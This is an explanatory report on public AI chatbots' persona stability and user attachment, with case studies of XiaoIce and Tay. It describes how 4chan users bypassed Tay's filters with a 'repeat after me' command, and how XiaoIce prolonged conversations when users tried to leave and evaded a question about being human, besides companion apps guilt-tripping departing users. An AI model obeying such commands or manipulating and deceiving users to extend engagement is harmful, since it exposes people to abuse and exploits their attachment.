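# Long-running public AI bots: how stable their personas were and how people became attached to them

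## What a bot's persona is made of, and how drift and attachment are measured

A public AI bot is a program that posts or talks to strangers as one recognisable character. Microsoft put an early large example, XiaoIce, on the Chinese platform Weibo in 2014. Companies and hobbyists have since run others on Twitter (now X), Tumblr and Bluesky, and in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where each user talks to a character alone. Some of these bots lasted a day and others have run for years. Their histories are evidence about whether a character stays the same while a large public talks to it, and what happens to the people who grow fond of it.

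A bot's persona is the recognisable character it presents through its name, voice, stated traits, opinions and habits. The bot's operator is the person or company that runs it and can change its instructions, model, memory or access.

### The layers of a persona

A bot's character comes from several components together. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the end of an AI companion company, distinguishes four of them: the character's written setting, the underlying model, the memory system and the safety policy. It adds that a product update can alter any of these without users knowing. Some bots also have extra training and a step that picks one reply from several drafts.

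Suppose an operator runs a bot with a public account, and its persona is a retired lighthouse keeper named Tam. Tam writes short, dry sentences, spent 31 years on the same rock, and never tells anyone it is safe to sail.

A language model writes the bot's posts by predicting what text comes next. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can imitate many different speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the hypothesis that this kind of training teaches models to simulate the personas in their corpus. A base model given ten of Tam's posts may well produce a convincing eleventh, followed by a rude reply from an imaginary stranger, because threads often continue that way. A model trained further as an assistant will keep to the task, but it will probably make Tam too tidy and obliging for a lighthouse keeper.

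Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used it to create 11 personas on three open models, starting each persona from about ten hand-written first-person statements. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic persona refused with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one with a remark about rivers carving stone. The fine-tuned personas also withstood attempts to break them out of role better than personas created with instructions alone. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings, suggests that fine-tuning also helps keep personas stable over long runs. A classifier tried to match lines to speakers, and fine-tuning cut the average change in its accuracy between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, though only 12 of 18 matched comparisons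 improved.

Instructions are easier to change, and most operators can do it in a minute. The persona specification, which is the written description of the character, often sits in a system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation each time it replies. Changing "dry" to "jolly" in Tam's specification makes the next post jolly. Some agent software splits this material across several files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as having separate files for personality (SOUL.md), working rules and memory.

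How clearly the specification shows in the text depends on the model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had produced each of 145,090 posts and comments by simulated agents. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Its accuracy was 50.8% on posts from Google's Gemma model alone, while personas showed least clearly in text from Alibaba's Qwen.

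Memory changes Tam in a different way. A stateful agent keeps notes from its conversations and reads them in later ones, so Tam can ask a daily correspondent about her boat instead of greeting her as a stranger. But if a user once joked that Tam hates Norwegians and the joke went into the notes, Tam may state it as an opinion months later.

The persona also depends on how a system chooses among candidate replies. It can draft several and send the one that scores highest on some formula. If the formula rewards long conversations, Tam starts ending every post with a question. If it rewards likes, Tam may get funnier and crueller, even though the model and specification are the same. Safety filters then check the chosen reply and can block or replace it. For example, when a follower asks about the night a colleague drowned, a filter might match a phrase about death and send a helpline number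 instead of the story, so the follower thinks Tam has become cold.

This is why copying a character's description rarely recreates the character. 爱范儿 reports that when users of the Chinese chatbot Doubao rebuilt their characters on other services, the sound of the voice, the way of talking and the memory all differed from the originals.

### What "stable" can mean

Consistency of stated facts is the easiest kind to check. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, score it in three ways, using a second language model as judge. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a bot's lines that agree with its specification, so Tam loses marks for claiming 20 years' service if the specification says otherwise. Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that don't conflict with any earlier line. It catches contradictions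 on matters the specification leaves open, such as Tam mentioning a sister in March and claiming to be an only child in June. For Q&A consistency, the judge answers a fixed set of questions from the conversation so far and compares the answers with those that follow from the specification. This can reveal a gradual change of belief that isn't visible in any single line. Using such scores as training rewards reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

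A bot can get every fact right and still stop sounding like itself. *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-playing systems, describes the test as whether the character would still be recognisable with the names removed. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Scores for background knowledge, style and staying in character all fell. They fell further when the user wanted recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about itself, and the answers came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. The dialogues fitted well within what each model could read at once, so lost text does not explain the result. They were also longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in a large public collection. This kind of fading is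 much more likely in a companion that continues one endless chat than in a bot that starts afresh for each post.

Consistency of conduct concerns what the bot does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a stated trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, when chance would give 50%. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly changed their questionnaire scores but barely changed their sycophancy. This gap between stated traits and behaviour may have narrowed, since the models are now old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the strongest) and the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a newer and much smaller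 test, still hints at a gap. It ran five agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without their personality file and found no clear difference in the range of things they did, though a test with five agents could easily miss a modest effect.

A persona can be stable without behaving the same way in every situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as having consistent values and behaviour that can be predicted from the character and the situation together. Tam may be gentle with a child and curt with a salesman. But if Tam tells a follower that the crossing looks fine tonight, the persona has changed, even if the tone is still dry.

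### Drift, manipulation and orders

Drift is a gradual change in a persona that nobody asked for. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 artificial conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas and tracked the models' internal activity along a line from assistant-like to un-assistant-like. Coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant end, but conversations about emotional troubles or about whether AI is self-aware moved far from it, even though nobody was trying to break the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on long programming sessions and found that the amount of drift varied greatly between models, and that neither a model's maker nor its reasoning grade predicted it. Summarising the earlier conversation, a common way of saving space, did not reliably reset the persona. The models were reading sessions that other systems had produced, so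 the test does not show how far each model drifts in its own work.

Unlike drift, manipulation is deliberate. Users coax, trick or train the bot into saying things its operator would not want. In an operator's change, someone with authority rewrites the specification, swaps the model or tightens the filter. Drift, manipulation and operator changes can look alike from outside, but when and where a change appears gives some indication of its cause. An operator's change tends to show in all replies at once, while manipulation shows mostly in replies to the people doing it, unless the bot learns from them and repeats what it learned to other users. But companies also release updates quietly and in stages, and then only the operator's records can show the cause.

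Drift is harder to define for agents that can edit their own personality file. Wilson and colleagues withheld that permission in their experiment to prevent drift. Even when an operator grants it, the resulting changes count as drift because nobody ordered them.

### Measuring drift in text

For a bot with a public archive, there is a simple measure that needs no access to its insides. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, applied it to agents with at least ten posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A program turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers, such that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher puts the posts in order of date, cuts the series in half and averages the vectors in each half. With E for the early average and L for the late one, drift is

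D = 1 − (E · L) / (|E| × |L|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the two averages, not their lengths. D is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but in this example Tam's have two, one for talk of the sea and one for talk of politics. Two early posts score (4, 0) and (2, 2), so their average, E, is (3, 1). Two late posts score (3, 1) and (1, 3), so their average, L, is (2, 2). Multiplying the matching entries of E and L and adding the results gives 3×2 + 1×2 = 8. The lengths of E and L are √10 and √8, whose product is about 8.94. Dividing 8 by this product gives a similarity of about 0.894. The drift is therefore about 0.11, because Tam has moved some way towards politics.

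Whether 0.11 is large depends on the program and the number of posts. Averages of only a few posts vary more by chance, which may partly explain why the least active Moltbook agents seemed to drift most. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the posts would show how much apparent drift chance alone produces.

Averaging can also miss large changes. If Tam's late posts scored (6, 0) and (0, 2), their average would still be (3, 1) and the drift would be zero, even though Tam now writes about either the sea or politics and never mixes them. A more serious problem is that the vectors mostly track subject matter. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that even vectors trained to recognise authors can pick up what a person writes about instead of how they write. A survey, *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), also reports that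 such vectors capture style only loosely. A low D is therefore decent evidence that a bot kept to its subjects, but weak evidence about its voice and almost no evidence about its conduct.

*SPASM* (2026) keeps the topic constant by asking the same questions before and during a conversation and comparing each answer with the first one, again by cosine distance. This design is better when an investigator can question the bot at will. It can't be used on a bot that has been shut down, and a stateful agent may store the questions in its memory.

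### Attachment, and what invites it

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers and later extended it to adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four behavioural signs of attachment. For example, a woman who has Tam as a private companion might open the app every lunch break (seeking closeness) and be miserable when the service fails (separation distress). She might go to Tam for comfort after a bad day (safe haven) and, because she feels supported, apply for a job she had been avoiding (secure base). De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four signs, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. Studies find benefits that carry over into the rest of users' lives, but they rarely compare them with the effects of other kinds of support.

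In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) set a much stricter standard for attachment. They use the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's definition of an affectional bond as a lasting, emotionally important bond with one particular figure, whom the person wants to stay near and is distressed to be separated from involuntarily. The bond is an attachment only if the person also draws security from that figure. Heavy use, liking and questionnaire answers do not establish this, so they want evidence of how people behave under stress. They also warn that a system which remembers a user's name and history will seem irreplaceable almost by design. They do accept grief over companion apps that have shut down as evidence of parts of an affectional bond.

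Their reading seems safer. The public record shows people visiting bots daily, taking comfort in them and being distressed at losing them. That is good reason to speak of "attachment" in the looser sense of a lasting emotional bond, but the idea that the bots served as a secure base is still mostly conjecture.

Fondness for a public figure is a different kind of bond. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the "parasocial" tie, in which television viewers feel close to performers who don't know them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that AI characters differ because they can talk back. They can also ask for things. De Freitas cites an audit in which all five companion platforms examined used guilt or similar pressure when users tried to leave. This plays on users' wish to look after someone as well as their wish for comfort.

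Whether people meet a bot in public or alone affects how attached they become and how easily they can tell that it has changed. Everyone who follows Tam's account reads the same posts, so followers can share the jokes and compare what they notice when the tone changes. Most of them are in roughly the same position as a television audience. When Tam is a private companion, there are thousands of separate Tams with the same specification but different memories, each responding to one person's news. This invites a closer bond, but nobody else can confirm that a particular Tam has changed.

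Group chats lie in between. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe Liv, an agent Borges built and added to nine chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Another wrote after an outage to check that Liv was okay. Borges and Gill distinguish these ties, which people formed by talking to Liv themselves, from those that viewers form by watching others interact. Their evidence comes only from Borges and his circle, and Borges now sells the product.

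### What the evidence on attachment can show

Much of what researchers know about these bonds comes from forums, where people write unprompted and often at length. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, collected 5,504 Reddit posts from companion communities using search phrases such as "soulmate" and "can't live without", but only 45% concerned the poster's own bot. That figure is somewhat uncertain, since three language models coded the posts and all agreed on this point for about 60% of them. People also post for an audience. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) could collect only the top-ranked posts from a forum that welcomes happy accounts, and probably missed anyone who had quit in disappointment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) drew on 137,154 posts but still treats its posters as a highly imperfect proxy for ChatGPT's users. Forum posts can show that a reaction exists and how people describe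 it, but not how common it is among users.

Surveys reach people who never post and ask everyone the same question. But they still depend on who volunteers, and asking people how much they would mourn a companion only measures the grief they predict. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) combined 41,867 forum posts and comments with a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews, which is a sensible way to learn what an experience is like but can't show how common it is.

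A natural experiment compares what people wrote before and after an event they did not choose, such as a company changing its bot on a particular day. Researchers have used Replika's changes and OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in this way. A sudden rise in sadness on that date is hard to attribute to users' private lives. But the event also changes who is posting, because it draws in angry users while contented ones may have nothing to add.

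Experiments avoid this problem by controlling which version of a bot people talk to. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and asked users each week for a month how sad they felt when the conversation ended. Sadness rose in every condition, by 1.92 percentage points a week, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. This is good evidence that relationship-seeking increases users' sadness at the end of a conversation, though that sadness is much milder than what people feel when they lose a companion of several years.

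## XiaoIce: a companion persona built to prolong conversation

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. The name means "Little Ice", and many news reports call the bot Xiaobing. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how the bot worked and describes it as a companion with which users should form long-term emotional connections. But all four authors were Microsoft staff writing about their own product, and two of them, Li Di and Harry Shum, later ran the company that took it over.

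### An 18-year-old by design

To design the persona for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, the team collected conversations from millions of people and labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not. Swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests counted against a person. Most people with the desired persona were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. The team wanted her to be reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and very knowledgeable without showing off. Other countries had different personas, such as Rinna in Japan.

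The data are weak support for the choice of character because they show which people were polite online, not whom a lonely user would like to talk to at night. Zhou and colleagues report no trial of the 18-year-old against any other character, so their results don't show how much of XiaoIce's popularity came from her age and sex.

The persona specification included a short profile, stored as a list of labelled values: age 18, female, occupation AI chatbot, interests music, games, films and singing. Fortune (2016) gave the age as 17 in March 2016, so the age may have changed once. When a user later asked whether XiaoIce had been 18 last year too, the bot joked that it had wished to stay 18 forever. In an example given for comparison, a model without a persona gave its age as 16, then as 18 when the question was reworded slightly.

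### One message through the system

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a 25-year-old salesman is nervous because his company wants him to sing in a competition. XiaoIce mentions that its idol is Ashin, the singer of the band Mayday. A few turns later the man writes, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

The message goes first to the dialogue manager, which keeps track of the conversation and decides what kind of response to give. Its working memory starts each session empty and stores what both sides write, the names they mention and labels for the emotions involved. The manager sends ordinary text to Core Chat, which handles open conversation, and photographs to a component that comments on images. Particular inputs trigger one of 230 narrower skills. For instance, an extremely negative message can start a routine called "Comforting Me for 33 Days". Core Chat also has a topic manager,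 which changes the subject when XiaoIce has too little information about the current one or when the user's replies become bland ("OK", "go on").

Next, the system rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own. This message needs little rewriting, but when the man goes on to say that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the system replaces "him" with "Ashin". Classifiers then describe the man's state in a vector, e_Q, which here is a list of labelled values. His topic is music and Ashin, his mood has moved from sad and nervous to neutral, and his opinion of the topic is neutral. The vector also holds details about him, including his age, job and quiet, serious personality.

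A second vector, e_R, describes the reply that the system is looking for. Hand-written rules work out its topic, mood and opinion from the user's, and the rest comes from XiaoIce's profile. In this case the reply should stay on Ashin, sound happy and positive, and come from an affectionate 18-year-old. The complete state of the dialogue is

s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R)

where Q_c is the rewritten message and C is the conversation before it.

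Three sources now propose replies. One is a database of paired messages and answers, taken from human conversations online and from XiaoIce's own past chats, which supplies up to 400 candidates. Another is a neural network that writes up to 20 new ones. It first merges the two vectors into one,

v = σ(W_Q^T e_Q + W_R^T e_R)

where W_Q and W_R are tables of weights learned in training and σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1. The network takes in v again before every word it writes, so that the persona affects the whole sentence and not just its opening. The last source, which also offers up to 400 candidates, is a collection of sentences from lectures and news articles. These are longer and more informative, and a map of related topics helps to find them, so that a question about Beijing can bring up the Great Wall.

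A ranking program scores each candidate by how well it fits the message, the wider conversation and the desired reply described by e_R. For a reply from the paired database, it also compares the new message with the message originally paired with that reply. The system then picks at random among the candidates above a set score, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The salesman receives "Why not? You don't like him?", which fits the character and prompts him to continue the conversation.

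If no candidate reply is good enough, XiaoIce uses a line written by an editor. The developers avoided "I don't know" and preferred something like "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

### Why the voice stayed stable

The persona determines which replies the database contains, as well as guiding how replies are written and ranked. Before any conversation starts, a filter removes stored replies that do not suit the character. By 2018, about 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Because the bot mostly repeats lines that have already passed a filter, its tone has little room to drift. The filter also protected the bot from users' influence, since Microsoft's Tay had turned abusive within a day on Twitter in 2016.

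XiaoIce's profile covers only a few stable facts, and XiaoIce can reuse a reply it first gave to one person in a conversation with another, stray details included. In the paper's transcripts, it tells one user that somebody rejected it that day and tells another, apparently, that its boyfriend is dead. Both lines suit a sympathetic teenager, but a judge scoring whether its lines were consistent across conversations would mark them down. Most users would never notice, because each saw only their own chats. The paper reports no measurement of consistency over weeks or months.

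### Conversation-turns per session

The developers' main measure of success was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. In the paper's transcripts, a turn is one message from the user and XiaoIce's answer. If a user has three sessions of 4, 10 and 40 turns, the CPS is (4 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 18. The 40-turn session pulls the average well above the other two.

Zhou and colleagues treat chat as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each turn, the system uses a policy to choose an action based on the current state. The user's response provides a reward and produces a new state. A top-level policy picks a skill, which then picks the replies until its part of the conversation is over. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected CPS. On the simplest reading, each turn earns a reward of 1, so the total reward for a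 session is its length.

If a user has the same probability q of leaving after every turn, the average session lasts 1/q turns. A CPS of 5 then means that the user has a 20% chance of leaving after each reply, and a CPS of 23 means a chance of about 4.3%. To raise CPS, a designer therefore needs replies that give people fewer reasons to stop.

The labels used to train the ranking program served the same aim. A reply scored 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic, suited the persona and was likely to drive the conversation forward. For a user with a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1, while an invitation to talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2. Because one score combined empathy, fit with the persona and the ability to keep the user talking, the ranking program could not learn to tell them apart.

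However, no algorithm ever maximised CPS across the whole system. Hand-written rules ran most of XiaoIce's skills, and its developers concede that the benefit of optimising everything within one framework remains unproved. Engineers improved XiaoIce by trial and error, relying heavily on A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. They usually compared the versions by CPS and the number of active users. The decision process is best understood as a description of the company's goal.

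### The numbers and the tests

The developers supplied all the figures in this table.

| Generation | Released | Average CPS | Active users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 |

For comparison, the paper gives a CPS of 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the best chat systems on Amazon's Alexa and 9 for conversations between humans. The human figure comes from the authors' own user study, which the paper does not describe.

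The figure of 660 million active users is less impressive than it looks, because the paper counts all subscribed users as active. Someone who followed the account in 2015 and never wrote to it again might still count. Fortune reported that in early 2016, 15 million of XiaoIce's 40 million Weibo followers were chatting with it. The reported total also stayed the same for years, and KrASIA's *Microsoft's Xiaoice chatbot to become its own company in China* still gave 660 million in 2020.

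Tests of single components mostly found small gains. The topic manager raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5 over a month. Adding the neural network and the database of lecture and news sentences to the paired database also raised it by 0.5, in two weeks. Comments on images, however, doubled the CPS of conversations that contained pictures. None of these tests accounts for the jump in CPS from 7 to 19 between the second and third generations, when XiaoIce gained several features at once.

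In a separate test, three judges rated replies on a scale from 0 to 2. The neural network alone averaged 0.40, stored replies alone 0.87, and the two together 1.09. The network's low score reflects the technology of the time, and a current language model could write all the replies itself.

The most informative test was of the empathy module, which produces the query and response empathy vectors (e_Q and e_R). On Weibo, the module did not significantly change the average number of conversation turns per session (CPS), but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The paper gives no matching figures for users without the module, so some of that growth may have had other causes.

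### Is a high CPS evidence of attachment?

The paper's best evidence of attachment is its account of one user over about two months. In his first session, he tries out XiaoIce's functions and asks whether it is human. Within two weeks he is chatting about a Japanese comic, and by the fourth week he asks what kind of boys girls like. After seven weeks he talks to XiaoIce almost every day and tells it not to stay up too late. Two weeks after that, in session 71, he comes to it because a girl has just turned him down.

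The user in the transcripts shows two of the four signs of attachment that De Freitas lists, since he seeks XiaoIce out and goes to it for comfort. The transcripts do not show how he felt when he could not reach it or whether its support made him bolder elsewhere. He is also only one user, and the developers chose him to illustrate success.

XiaoIce received love letters and gifts, according to a 2018 Microsoft blog post quoted by TipRanks, and KrASIA reported that many men in China called it their "virtual girlfriend". The comforting routine had started in more than 50 million sessions by the time of the paper. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper by the developers, mentions users who reported emotional support, a sense of belonging and a more positive outlook, but gives no number. Some users very likely became attached to XiaoIce, but how many is unknown, and most of the evidence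 comes from the company.

CPS adds little evidence about attachment, since long sessions can also come from games, boredom or an argument. A woman who writes to XiaoIce for five turns every night before sleeping would have a CPS of 5, while one who plays word games with it for 60 turns once a month would have a CPS of 60. Yet the first would be much more likely to miss XiaoIce if it disappeared. Similarly, the scores of 23 and 9 do not show that people are more attached to XiaoIce than to their friends.

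The developers' own results support this doubt. They credit the empathy module with substantially strengthening users' emotional connection to XiaoIce, but CPS did not change significantly when they tested the module. If they are right about the module, CPS failed to detect the emotional connection it was supposed to measure. How often people return, especially when they are upset, would be a better measure, and their distress when the bot is unavailable would be better still.

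### Engagement and dependence

An operator scores better on a measure like CPS when users can't stop talking to the bot. The average rises when someone gives up seeing friends and talks to XiaoIce all evening, and falls when someone feels better after three turns and goes out.

At turn 10 of his conversation with XiaoIce, the salesman writes that he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, but adds that it is going to see its idol in its dreams. He asks about the idol, XiaoIce offers him a song, and the conversation lasts another nine turns. Zhou and colleagues present this as the topic manager working as intended, since the user was about to end the conversation. In another of their examples, a woman waiting for a late train says good night, and XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. She stays and talks about a recent break-up. She also says that she knows XiaoIce is a bot and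 is glad of it anyway, so the long conversation may well have done her good, though CPS would have gone up either way.

Microsoft's XiaoIce team partly addressed this problem. They averaged CPS over one to six months, and argued that tricks such as replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" lengthen one conversation but drive people away later. They also kept adding skills that finish a task quickly, such as checking the weather, although these shorten sessions, so they did not pursue CPS blindly. But averaging over months doesn't guard against dependence, because dependent users keep coming back. It can even hide the harm from such tricks, because users who leave in irritation have no more sessions to count and the average then comes from those who stayed. Only the number of users would reveal the loss.

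"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" warns that the bot's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that users might become addicted. It says the user should stay in control unless the system detects possible harm to the user or others. XiaoIce may then suggest that someone who starts a long activity at 2 a.m. go to bed, and a 30-minute timeout forces small breaks in very long conversations. The paper adds that the bot should help people connect with other people and never leave them in doubt that it is a machine.

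These rules are sensible, but there is little sign that they had much effect. The longest text conversation in the paper ran for 29 hours and 33 minutes and 7,151 turns, or about one turn every 15 seconds, so the timeout either came later or interrupted very little. The honesty rule fits badly with the paper's opening example, in which a new user asked whether XiaoIce was human and it told him he would find out by chatting more. The paper reports no test of whether heavy users became lonelier or saw less of their friends, and without one there was no measure of these harms to weigh against CPS.

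### Bans, a spin-off and the position in 2026

XiaoIce was first removed three days after its launch. Tencent, which owns WeChat, took down Microsoft's chatbots over privacy and foul language, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. Microsoft then put XiaoIce on other platforms, and it was soon back in Tencent's apps too.

Political questions were a harder problem. By November 2016 XiaoIce was deflecting some questions with "I don't want to talk about it", and Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it filtered a range of topics, without naming them. Fortune (2017) reported that in August 2017 Tencent took XiaoIce and another company's bot offline after XiaoIce said that its "China dream" was to go to America. When asked about its patriotism, XiaoIce replied that it was having its period and wanted a rest, according to The Verge's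 *Chinese chatbots taken offline* (2017). Tencent said only that it was adjusting services from outside companies, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, but the screenshots users had shared make it fairly clear that political answers were the reason.

XiaoIce was still in character in these replies. A cheeky excuse suited her 18-year-old persona, and the reply about America could have passed any check on her character. A filter for sympathy and tone does not test whether a line is politically acceptable, and Zhou and colleagues note that even a plain "Yes" can offend in the wrong context. Tencent later banned XiaoIce a third time, from WeChat, for breaking a rule on public accounts. The South China Morning Post reported that Tencent did not say what the bot had done.

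In July 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that XiaoIce would become an independent company with Harry Shum as chairman and Li Di as chief executive. Microsoft kept a stake and licensed the technology to the new firm. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off 'Sassy' Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) described the stake as small and reported that the move would cut the staff by two thirds.

The independent company's main businesses came to include virtual humans and digital employees, according to *独家对话"小冰之父* (2026), an interview with Li in the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技. Li said that Shum barred him from training large language models in China in 2023, so XiaoIce missed the boom that followed ChatGPT. He also said that he lost his post while investigating corruption inside the company. The article dates this to 2024 in one place and 2023 in another, and it gives only Li's side.

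Li has since founded a new company, Nextie, which began a closed test of a product called Xiao Tuanzi on 17 September 2026, the day he treats as XiaoIce's birthday. The product uses a group of AI agents that can lose their temper, refuse requests and vote one another out. Li now thinks a virtual boyfriend made only for chatting is too small an idea. Such products in China also face new rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect around mid-July (TechNode, 2026). Li now calls counts of daily users worthless and would rather compare computing costs with revenue. Long conversations are less attractive to a company when it has to pay for a large model to generate every turn.

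Li told the interviewer that he used to feel he had thrown XiaoIce away, but now regards whatever he is building as XiaoIce. Xiao Tuanzi has a different name, model and owner, so people who used to say good night to the 18-year-old XiaoIce would probably not recognise her in it.

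## Tay: a Twitter bot turned abusive by users within a day

In March 2016 Microsoft released a bot called Tay to the American public on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), Tay used XiaoIce's technology and had the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had praised Hitler and insulted several real people.

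Tay wrote in slang, emojis and GIFs, told jokes, gave horoscopes, and made "fun but honest comments" on people's selfies. Improvisational comedians had written some of its training material. Its persona included a love of electronic dance music and a favourite Pokémon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft advertised it as having "zero chill". Reporters who tried it in the first hours found it funny, rude, sometimes confusing and much like a real teenager.

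### 23 and 24 March 2016

Tay's first tweet, at 8:14 am Eastern time on 23 March, was a long "hello" to the world with a picture of a globe. According to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, someone posted about the bot at about 2 pm on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for offensive pranks. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, went through these threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that users spent the afternoon harassing Tay more or less at random, with little effect. Then one of them discovered by accident that if a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would agree and post whatever the user sent next. Five minutes later, instructions were on 4chan. Thomas puts the discovery at 16:50 but doesn't name a time zone. He was probably using Pacific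 time (making it about 7:50 pm in the eastern United States), because only then does his time for the first thread match Know Your Meme's.

The trick also spread to 8chan, a similar forum, and other Twitter users joined in when they saw it worked. By midnight Tay had posted that Hitler was right and that it hated Jews, and had recited a white supremacist slogan at a user's request. It had also called Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, a "whore".

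Tay posted just after midnight that it needed sleep, and Microsoft switched it off. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) counted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute. Microsoft was deleting the worst of them that morning, so later accounts rely heavily on screenshots.

On 30 March, Microsoft reactivated Tay's account, which it said was a mistake. Tay posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them reading "You are too fast, please take a rest…", before Microsoft switched it off again. These tweets included Tay's own username, so it may have been answering itself.

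### Echoes and unprompted posts

The best evidence of how Tay's "repeat after me" command worked is one user's conversation, described in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then tried the command and got the remark. Whatever kept Tay's ordinary replies off the subject apparently did not apply to the command.

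Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. But prepared answers don't help if users can bypass them and dictate what the bot says.

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that Tay almost always posted the objectionable ones because users had told it to repeat their words. Users then took a screenshot of only the last step, so Tay seemed to have thought of the remark itself. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample and no count, but The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users.

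Tay wrote some of its offensive tweets without being told to repeat them. When a user asked in an ordinary chat whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said it was made up. It also called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero, but said elsewhere that she was not a real woman. The Verge confirmed that nobody had told Tay to repeat either remark about Jenner.

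Tay's photo feature produced another kind of offensive post. The bot could circle a face in a picture and put a caption over it. The same feature produced a harmless joke when the face was Donald Trump's and an offensive one when it was Hitler's.

### Did Tay learn to be abusive?

The usual press explanation was that Tay learned continuously from its users, so hostile users taught it hostile opinions. IEEE Spectrum still gave this explanation in its 2019 article, alongside the command. Microsoft had encouraged this explanation. Before the release, Microsoft researcher Kati London said that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, and in its first statement the company blamed the inappropriate replies on what Tay was learning.

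Tay's "learning" could mean several things. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. A bot can remember one user's tastes without repeating that user's phrases to strangers. A few hundred people on 4chan could have corrupted Tay for everyone only if it also reused what they said when talking to others.

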